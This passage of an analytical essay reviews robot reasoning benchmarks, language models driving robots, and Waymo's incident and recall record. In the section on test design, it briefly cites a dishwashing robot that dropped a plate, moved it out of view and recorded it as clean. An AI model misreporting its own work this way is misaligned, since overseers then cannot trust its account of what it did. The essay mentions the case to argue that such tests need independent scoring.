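| None | 76.5% | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Camera position | 1.1% | 15.8% | 59.7% |
| Robot's starting position | 4.1% | 6.6% | 37.2% |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8% | 61.0% | 81.5% |
| Lighting | 4.4% | 79.6% | 85.8% |
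| Background | 25.3% | 78.5% | 92.4% |
| Image noise | 19.3% | 79.4% | 76.7% |
| Layout of objects | 31.6% | 70.4% | 77.1% |

OpenVLA-OFT seems to cope well with reworded instructions, partly because it ignores the words. When Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to reach for the soup anyway. A test of rewording therefore needs a second test in which the new words call for a different action.

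Some differences between policies have mundane causes. OpenVLA-OFT has a second camera on the robot's wrist, which still gets a close view of the object when someone moves the main camera. After such a move, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.7% of the time, compared with 16.8% for a version without the wrist camera. This 43-point gain is larger than most gains researchers have reported from reasoning.

### The best scores a year later

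Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen a great deal. *ΔWAM* (October 2026), which describes a world action model, reports an overall success rate of 87.8%. When the robot starts from a different position, the model succeeds 96.2% of the time. It still has trouble when the camera has been moved or the objects have been greatly rearranged.

The VLA π0.5, which was trained on a lot of ordinary robot data, is only 2.1 points behind ΔWAM overall, although it doesn't predict video as ΔWAM does. ERVLA, the policy that learned from written reasoning, scored 86.9% in its developers' tests. All three score within about two points of one another, so several approaches seem to achieve similar results, at least on this benchmark.

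LIBERO-PRO is much further from being solved. Guo and colleagues tested VPP2, their video-predicting policy, on the benchmark's two hardest kinds of change. When the objects had moved, VPP2 succeeded 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.8% for π0.5. When the task had changed, VPP2 succeeded 47.8% of the time, compared with 1.3% for π0.5.

π0.5 scores about 86% on LIBERO-Plus but 1.3% on part of LIBERO-PRO, another altered version of LIBERO, probably because the two benchmarks change different things. Most LIBERO-Plus changes, such as new lighting or a new background, leave the right action more or less the same, so a policy can succeed by carrying on as before. When LIBERO-PRO changes the task, the practised action becomes wrong. A fire truck across the road is more like the changed task, because the driver must not carry on.

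The new LIBERO-PRO tasks use familiar objects and actions, and the instruction specifies what the robot should do. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes the official procedure, which runs 200 attempts for each kind of change in each of four task groups. This is a good way to find which changes make a policy fail. But no event interrupts the task, and the robot never has to decide that the instruction no longer makes sense.

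### Language models in charge of robots

Unlike an ordinary robot policy, a general-purpose language model has broad knowledge, covering topics such as dishwashers, chess and emergency vehicles, but probably little practice at moving a robot's body. If broad knowledge and reasoning are what robots lack, such a model should be able to control a robot it has barely used fairly well.

Butter-Bench, a 2025 test from Andon Labs, put language models in charge of a robot vacuum cleaner and asked them to help deliver butter in an office. The best model scored 40%, while people controlling the same robot averaged 95%. In one task, which was close to the original proposal, the robot had to notice that the person who wanted the butter had left the expected spot and ask where they were. The models struggled most with planning multi-step routes and with social understanding, and extra training in reasoning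 about physical spaces didn't improve their scores.

Newer models do much better on other tests. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November test in which models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes, in which it could write notes and code. It then started again with only those notes and code, and attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and details.

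OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43, and GPT-6.2 Sol, another OpenAI model, in 41. The tasks varied enormously in difficulty:

| Kind of task | What the robot had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Work out an answer, then act | Play a melody on a toy piano, deliver checkmate, add a number on an abacus | GPT-6.2 Astra perfect on the piano and abacus |
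| Pick up and place | Put a box on a shelf, a dish in a dishwasher and laundry in a washing machine | Five dishes racked in 90 episodes across all models, and no laundry loaded |
| Fit parts and use tools | Fit a part to a cart on a conveyor, pour water through a coffee dripper, water plants | GPT-6.2 Astra perfect on the conveyor |
| Walk | Reach a goal without moving a package | Every model managed this in every navigation episode |

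The piano, abacus and conveyor tasks account for 30 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes. The model could do a sum and show the answer on the abacus, but it couldn't get a single shirt into the washing machine. Loading a washing machine is easy to describe, so the models presumably lacked control of the hands and cloth.

Results on real arms follow a similar pattern. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The model put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. It chose where the gripper should go, and ordinary control software worked out the joint movements. When it controlled a four-legged robot's walk directly, at 50 commands a second, it lasted only five seconds because it could not respond fast enough.

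Anthropic reported in July 2026 that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a trained controller. A benchmark score therefore reflects both the model and the control software, and a better controller could raise it without any improvement in the model's reasoning.

Progress has been fast. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports results from XDOF, a robot infrastructure company that tests models on real two-armed robots. Its benchmark, Ember-0, has 16 tasks with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% two months later. The newer model tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt. No model had spread out the shirt in 143 earlier attempts.

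Several Ember-0 tasks require the robot to work out how to reach a goal. It has to pull a towel to bring a distant soft toy within reach, tilt a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl, or find a sticky note and follow the instruction on it. GPT-6.2 Astra also improved on tasks like these. For a robot that has seen no demonstrations of the towel trick, the towel task comes about as close as any benchmark to the sort of inference in Levine's examples.

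Language models now also compete with policies built for robots. On RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated two-armed tasks, Guo and colleagues list GPT-6 Astra at 22.5%, compared with 6.9% for π0.5 and 32.3% for VPP2, which had trained for the benchmark. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks robot policies across many benchmarks, and language models held the top two places in November. Playground has followed five of these benchmarks since the start of 2025. At first, the best policy could succeed at least four times in five on only 17% of their tasks. A year later the figure was 25%, and three months after that it was 43%, but most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

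These results are good evidence that general training can replace a lot of robot data, but weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning itself. GPT-6.2 Astra may be better than its predecessor at judging distances, writing control code or learning from its notes, and the benchmarks don't separate these abilities from written reasoning. Running the same model with its reasoning switched off or cut short would help to show how much the reasoning contributes. It's also hard to rule out that the training data included robot material.

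Single demonstrations are even harder to interpret. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra used a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image, with very good results after five iterations. This was surprising for a language model, but Levine told The Peterman Post that generalisation is a property of many trials, and that a dull task with a new object in a new room can be harder than a backflip the robot has practised millions of times.

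He also described a robot that took two shirts out of a hamper at once. He expected this to end the attempt, but the robot separated them, put one back and folded the other. He said that in retrospect, with some investigation, one could trace this behaviour to a piece of training data.

### A high score on a fixed line

Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a VLA, in November (Parada, 2026). Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid used it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot took metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into sorted containers in the order the line needed. Another model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

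This was a proof of concept in a real factory, which is more demanding than a laboratory. But 宋 (2026) reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that Google did not disclose the number of attempts, how long they lasted or the pace of the line. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of further training had greatly improved the robot's performance, and that its performance dropped very little on the real line. The developers had therefore prepared the robot for this job. If the 96% applies to each bracket and the robot picks one a minute, it would make a mistake about every 25 minutes.

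The score says almost nothing about unusual events, because there are too few of them to affect it. If a fraction r of the picks are unusual, then

overall success = (1 − r) × success on ordinary picks + r × success on unusual picks.

Suppose one pick in a thousand is unusual, perhaps because a bracket is bent or someone has left a glove in the bin. A robot that handles every such case will score only 0.1 percentage points higher than an otherwise identical robot that handles none. A test of 1,000 picks could not reliably detect that difference, because chance alone would typically move a score of 96% by about 0.6 points. Collecting 50 unusual cases would take about 50,000 picks.

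Working on a production line for a long time may not teach a robot much about unusual situations. Levine gives the example of an arm that makes a million welds a month on a car assembly line. Its owner collects a huge amount of data, but that data alone is unlikely to produce anything more capable than a robot that welds cars.

Google DeepMind also tried the model on more than 200 other tasks. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), success at closing the lid of a toolbox rose from 0% with an earlier model to 93%, taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table from 29% to 75%, and sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%. These are big improvements in skill, but the scores don't show whether the robot generalises better or has practised with these objects.

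In 2025 Physical Intelligence had a robot make espresso drinks for 13 hours. Over that many hours, coffee spills, and cups end up in slightly different places, so the robot had to cope with a good deal of ordinary variation. However, a person still issued the high-level commands, including the one to clean up. The person noticed the mess and decided what to do about it, and the robot carried out the decision, so the run is evidence mainly about the last of the four links in the proposal.

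### What a test of unusual situations would need

Developers should not be able to practise the test cases, so someone else would have to write them after training has finished. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* shows what tends to happen when developers know the tasks in advance. The designer chose tasks that he thought would require robots to go beyond what they could learn from demonstrations, such as inserting a key or spreading peanut butter. He expected these to need a sense of touch, but developers could get a robot with only cameras to do them by having someone demonstrate a task hundreds of times by remote control. The robots beat the test within months, which is a real achievement, but publishing a list of tasks also lets developers practise them.

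Test cases written after a model is trained may still resemble its training data. A new fire-truck scene, for example, could be similar to many that the model has trained on. To show that a case is new, the test's designers would need to say what is unusual about it, and developers would need to search their training data for similar examples, as Physical Intelligence did for its air fryer task.

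The robot should get only an ordinary instruction. If one of the plates is cracked, "put the plates away" tests whether the robot notices, but "put away the plates that aren't cracked" reveals the problem. The test should count the time the model spends reasoning, so that a correct answer after five seconds is late if a cup has already fallen. Judges should score what happened without relying on the robot's own account. Levine described a dishwashing robot that dropped a plate, drove to where the plate was out of view, and recorded it as clean.

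A test that counts only finished tasks gives no credit to a robot that stops and asks for help when it finds a child's hand in the drawer, while one that counts only accidents gives full marks to a robot that never moves. Each unusual case therefore needs to be paired with a similar ordinary one in which the robot should carry on.

Suppose that finishing a task safely earns 1 point, a safe stop in an unusual case earns half a point, and causing harm costs a point. Stopping in an ordinary case earns nothing. Here are three invented robots:

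| Robot | Unusual cases | Ordinary cases | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stops | Stops in 100% | Stops in 100% | 0.25 |
| Never stops | Finishes 30%, causes harm in 70% | Finishes 95%, fails harmlessly in 5% | 0.28 |
| Stops when unsure | Finishes 40%, stops in 50%, causes harm in 10% | Finishes 85%, stops in 15% | 0.70 |

The scheme ranks the most sensible robot first, but it gives almost the same score to a useless robot and a dangerous one. A different penalty for harm would separate them, though people will disagree about how large it should be. Publishing the separate rates would be better, because a hospital and a warehouse could then weigh them differently. The 15% rate of needless stops would also be far more annoying in practice than it looks here, because a working robot spends nearly all its day on ordinary cases.

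Stopping is sometimes the dangerous choice, so the benchmark's designers would have to decide which responses are safe before they see what any robot does. Otherwise, they might be tempted to approve whatever the best-known system did.

A benchmark of unusual situations would need more than a few dozen cases. If a robot causes no harm in 100 cases, its true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3%. Each case is also new only once, because developers will train on the ones their robots fail. XDOF already expects models to outgrow Ember-0 soon, only months after the best of them failed four times in five. The benchmark would therefore need a steady supply of new cases, and probably people whose job is to invent them.

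## The record of driverless cars on public roads

Driverless cars encounter unusual situations on public roads without anyone having to stage them. Waymo is the best company to study because its cars have driven more than 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and Waymo says they use a slow reasoning model in rare situations. In August 2026, it gave the example of a police officer using hand signals at a collision.

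Incidents on the road are unplanned, and a late or wrong action has real consequences. But nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the reasoning model contributed to a particular decision. If a car drives into a closed lane, the model may have produced a wrong answer, produced the right answer too late, or not been used at all.

Incidents can't provide a success rate either, because a car that handles an unusual situation well seldom makes the news. Much of the detail about incidents comes from recall reports, which companies write themselves and file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. A recall of driverless cars may involve only a software update or a limit on where the cars can go.

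### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across much of the city.

Waymo's cars already had a rule to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. However, a car sometimes also sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that its choice is the safest, a precaution Waymo introduced early in its deployment. During the blackout, these requests arrived faster than the workers could answer them, and cars waited in the road.

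Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. That is about one long stop for every four or five dark traffic signals crossed. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) instead describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Wang's version is more plausible, because Fortune puts Waymo's San Francisco fleet in the hundreds and one car could stall several times.

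Asking for help is sensible for a single car, which loses a minute and may avoid a crash, but the cars in a fleet have to share the people who answer. Suppose 1,000 cars share 20 remote workers, each of whom can answer two questions a minute. If each car asks one question an hour on an ordinary day, the workers receive about 17 questions a minute and can answer 40.

In a blackout, suppose each car has a question after every ten minutes of driving. If no car had to wait, there would be 100 questions a minute. The queue therefore grows until only 400 cars are still moving, since 400 cars ask 40 questions a minute. The other 600 are waiting, each for an average of

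600 / 40 = 15 minutes.

These invented numbers illustrate how a fleet can stall without any car becoming more cautious at a given junction. The cars are normally uncertain at different times, but the blackout made them uncertain at the same time. A flood or an earthquake could do the same. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide.

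In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have to free particular cars first. He suggests that this is hard for a system that treats each car as independent. The "level 4" label is for cars that can reach a safe state without human help, and Smith argues that a car may not deserve it if it waits for help in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not wait.

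SFCTA reports that at least three of the stalled cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes the head of the city's emergency department as saying that dispatchers made 31 calls. Workers had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand.

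These details took time to come out. In January, Waymo told a state regulator at a conference that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The city did not hear the fuller account until March, and Waymo still would not tell it how long the cars had obstructed traffic.

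Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. The two kinds of failure are hard to separate fully, because the software determined when a car requested help, and Waymo later changed it. Still, Koopman's point implies that a test of one car, however good, would have missed the problem.

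In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, he goes further and argues that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University and former adviser to NHTSA, wants companies to have backup remote workers. Both favour extra permit requirements for large fleets.

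Waymo has since found a way to notify all its cars of a regional power cut, so that they can cross dark junctions without requesting help. This should help in the next blackout, but the company has to recognise the blackout and notify the cars, so the fix doesn't improve a car's own ability to work out what is happening.

### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. From September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

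NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed that December, explains why Waymo's cars sometimes moved off while waiting for school buses. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release that August changed how they predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes determined that a waiting car was blocking the school bus, or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way.

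According to the report, the system "reasoned that it should proceed". This may be ordinary engineering language, and it doesn't show that Waymo's VLM was involved. But the mistake resembles a reasoning error. Two sensible rules, to wait for a school bus and not to obstruct one, conflicted, and the system applied the wrong one because it had misjudged what the bus needed.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and November 17, 2025, so that they would prioritise waiting for the bus. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. But the Austin school district reported another violation on December 1, according to CBT News, and two more the following January.

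One of the January cases failed differently, because a remote worker gave the car wrong information. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Several drivers passed the bus while the car waited. The worker answered "No", although the bus's lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, and the car then drove past the bus.

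This car did almost exactly what the original proposal recommends. It noticed the bus, stopped, and asked for help when it was unsure, but the answer it received was wrong. The NTSB has not determined why. A person viewing a scene remotely can also miss things, so human confirmation doesn't guarantee a correct decision. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped, which suggests that human drivers are a low standard of comparison here.

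On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars to investigate whether an earlier recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says that most of the incidents came after Waymo had finished installing the new software. It lists 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. These totals are hard to reconcile with that timing, because Austin had already counted 19 by December 2025.

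Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to record the violation and issue a ticket, and schools close for the summer.

A Waymo car struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026. NHTSA opened an investigation. The cause is not yet clear enough to say whether anything about the scene was unusual for the car.

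### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going.

The car noticed the hazard and slowed down, as Levine's driver does on seeing the fire truck, but it also needed to judge that it should stop. The report doesn't explain why it kept going. The system may have had to weigh a possible flood against the risk of being hit from behind if it stopped on a fast road.

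Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. As an interim remedy, it used weather restrictions and map changes to keep them off fast roads that might flood. This did not require the cars to judge water any better. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall in May, Waymo was still developing a final remedy.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned roadworks, one on April 11 and five on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

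NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives different explanations for the two groups. The Phoenix cars did not recognise the closure signs. The Bay Area cars failed to recognise the roadworks, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A passenger told The Washington Times (2026) that the trouble began as the lanes merged. This is only one person's impression of one ride, but it fits the idea that the car was trying to avoid other traffic.

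Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents. In June it recalled 3,871 cars and updated their software to recognise roadworks better, give roadworks more priority, and slow the car when it might already be driving through them. It also improved its information about planned closures. Waymo began returning to freeways on June 25.

Between October 1 and November 6, Waymo recorded eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes. On November 6, it changed the software again so that its cars would encounter such lanes less often. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones, according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

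The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the agency cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrections. In one of the agency's two main examples, three cars entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) dates this to November 5, but it may be the incident that the recall notice dates to November 9.

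The other example involved a traffic break, in which police cars drive in front of freeway traffic to slow it all down. A Waymo car tried to get past. Rivers (2026) adds in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. The car may have treated the police cars as slow traffic to overtake, though no official account confirms this. If it did, detecting them more accurately would not have helped unless the car also recognised what they were doing.

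Waymo then stopped all its freeway rides, and on November 19 it filed a recall of 4,488 cars. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), another Reuters report, says the company was still working on a remedy. Waymo has to show that its cars can handle roadworks, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before they can return to California's freeways.

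### An officer's signals

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, over how its cars behave at junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic. According to Reuters, the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer.

The company had used this type of situation in August to illustrate the purpose of its VLM. The car apparently interpreted the officer's signals correctly at first. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals, so the car may have behaved as though the instruction had lapsed once its view of the officer was blocked. A person would normally assume that the officer was still there and still wanted them to wait.

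If that reading is correct, the car lacked the ability to keep track of something out of sight, which a good world model should have. A VLM that examines each image separately could interpret every visible gesture correctly and still make this mistake. Waymo completed a software update for the problem on November 6, before it filed the recall.

### Where the chain broke

The table sorts the incidents by which of the proposal's four links (noticing, inferring, choosing and acting in time) seems to have failed.

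| Incident | Link that failed | Basis for saying so | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout | Acting in time | Inference from Waymo's account | New software and changes to staffing |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Inferring what the bus needed, then choosing | Recall report | New software |
| School bus, January 12 | Inference, by the remote worker | Preliminary NTSB account | Investigation continues |
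| Flooded road | Choosing an action | Inference from the recall report | Withdrawal |
| Phoenix ramp closures | Noticing | Recall report | Withdrawal, then new software |
| Bay Area roadworks, May | Noticing, choosing, or both | Recall report | Withdrawal, then new software |
| Closed lanes, autumn 2026 | Probably noticing or choosing | Inference from quoted parts of the recall report | New software, then withdrawal |
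| Police traffic break | Probably inferring what the police were doing | Inference from news reports | Withdrawal |
| Officer's signals | Inferring that the signal still applied | Inference from brief news reports | New software |

The Phoenix failure was the only one that clearly began with a car not detecting something important. In the other cases, the cars had often detected the dark traffic light, bus or deep water but went wrong afterwards. A better alarm for unusual scenes would have made little difference in those cases. The base-rate problem would also make nearly all of a car's alerts false.

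The number of incidents of each kind doesn't show how often each link fails. The seven cars in the Bay Area ran the same software and met similar roadworks on the same day, so they are closer to one repeated test than to seven independent ones. When one human driver misreads some cones, the next driver may read them correctly, but the next Waymo will probably repeat the mistake. The first car could warn the rest of the fleet, provided that someone or something recognises its mistake quickly.

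Cars pass school buses and roadworks every day, and Waymo's fleet must have handled a great many of them correctly. The trouble seems to have come from a detail that changed the right response, such as a gap between cones wide enough to drive through. So the incidents are better evidence of how the cars handle the long tail of rare variations on familiar scenes than of how they handle scenes unlike anything in the training data.

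Some responses change the software so that the car behaves differently when it meets the situation again. Others keep cars away from the situation, which is a kind of fallback manoeuvre for a whole fleet. This withdrawal can be the safest choice while engineers work on a problem, but a company that avoids flooded roads has not shown that its cars can cope with them.

Even the software fixes came from people who studied a failure and then changed the system, which is learning from experience rather than reasoning on the spot. Violations involving school buses and entries into closed freeway lanes both continued after Waymo's fixes. The fleet and its mileage grew over the same period, so the rate of these incidents per mile may still have fallen.

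### Waymo's crash statistics

Waymo's main reply to its critics is that its cars crash much less often than human drivers do. According to Potter, the company claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes and an 82% reduction in crashes that cause injuries, compared with human drivers. In March, Waymo reported an 88% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or worse in San Francisco.

If these figures are right, they matter more to most road users than the list of incidents does. But they are averages that mostly reflect ordinary driving, so Waymo's cars could have far fewer crashes overall and still be more dangerous than human drivers in unusual situations. Suppose human drivers would have 100 injury crashes over a certain distance, five of them in unusual situations, and Waymo's cars would have 18, or 82% fewer. If all 18 happened in unusual situations, the cars would be more than three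 times as dangerous there as people, and the overall reduction would still be 82%. Nothing suggests that the true split is this extreme.

Crash figures also leave out some kinds of harm, such as when an ambulance was stuck behind a stationary robotaxi for 40 minutes. KQED mentions another case in March 2026, when a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin.

The company also says that none of the closed-lane incidents in the November recall led to a collision or an injury, but 11 cases are too few to be very reassuring. Even if 24% of such incidents led to a collision, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none in 11 independent incidents (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05). Three of the 11 happened on the same day, so the evidence is even weaker than that. A worker standing in a closed lane also has much less protection than someone in a car.

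### The dispute over end-to-end driving

Waymo and its rivals disagree about how to build a system that can handle such situations. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems, which they say are capable of humanlike reasoning. An end-to-end system is a single neural network that takes in raw sensor data and directly outputs driving commands. If the companies are right, a general ability to understand the road could save them many of the 15-plus years Waymo has spent on its system.

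Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that the company had tried purely end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety standard at its scale of operation. He said that even the largest AI models still make things up, and that a car cannot go back and try again after a mistake.

The two sides differ less than this suggests. Waymo has replaced many small, specialised networks with a few large ones, because it found that data is often a better guide than engineers' assumptions. But it insists on keeping a separate validation layer, which blocks any proposed path that breaks traffic law or is physically impossible.

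An independent check is worth having because a single network that misreads a scene has nothing else to correct it. Rule checks prevented most of the collisions in the AutoAgent0 simulations. But a check can block only what it can detect as wrong. A closed freeway lane is physically easy to drive in, and only the cones make it illegal to enter. If Waymo's layer works as the company described it in August, it must have failed to block the paths that took cars into closed lanes in October and November. It may be better at preventing collisions than at detecting when the car has misread a scene, which would fit both the low crash rate and the repeated entries into closed lanes.

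A supporter of end-to-end driving could also cite the school-bus recall. Waymo's engineers had built in a feature to keep cars out of the way of buses, which conflicted with the duty to stop for them. A network that learned both habits together from good human driving might never have separated them. But it might also have learned to drive past stopped school buses, as many people do. Waymo's engineers identified their fault within about six weeks of the first known event, and a fault spread across one large network would probably be harder to find.

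Waymo also argues that nothing can replace driving with nobody in the car, because human supervisors and simulations may mask difficult situations without anyone intending it. The company's record supports this, since its cars have failed on public roads despite tens of billions of miles of simulation. But Waymo could have foreseen some of these failures without driverless testing, because the Phoenix roadworks were planned and power cuts are a known hazard in California.

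Learning this way puts some of the burden on other people. Smith argues that emergency workers in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising the development of driverless cars. He wants Waymo to explain much more fully what happened in each incident, why it happened, and what the company has changed since. That would help researchers as well as the public. If Waymo also published its VLM's output from before each failure, researchers could begin to tell whether the VLM reasoned badly or the car failed to use good reasoning.

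Axios notes that the safety standards Waymo favours would also help Waymo, which has the longest record and the most driverless miles. Waymo's argument may still be right, but its interest in the outcome is a reason to want independent evidence, ideally from a comparison of similar cars on similar roads with and without the validation layer.

### Other fleets

The closest precedent is Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and regulators revoked the company's permit. Insurance Journal reports that this eventually led Cruise to stop operating. But one accident is little evidence of how Cruise's cars handled unusual situations in general.

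Waymo's long list of recalls does not show that its cars are worse than those of Tesla or Amazon's Zoox. A smaller fleet meets fewer strange situations, and one that stays off freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane. A supervisor on board may also prevent an incident by taking over in time. A fair comparison would need the number of driverless miles on each type of road, the number of incidents, and how often a person had to help.
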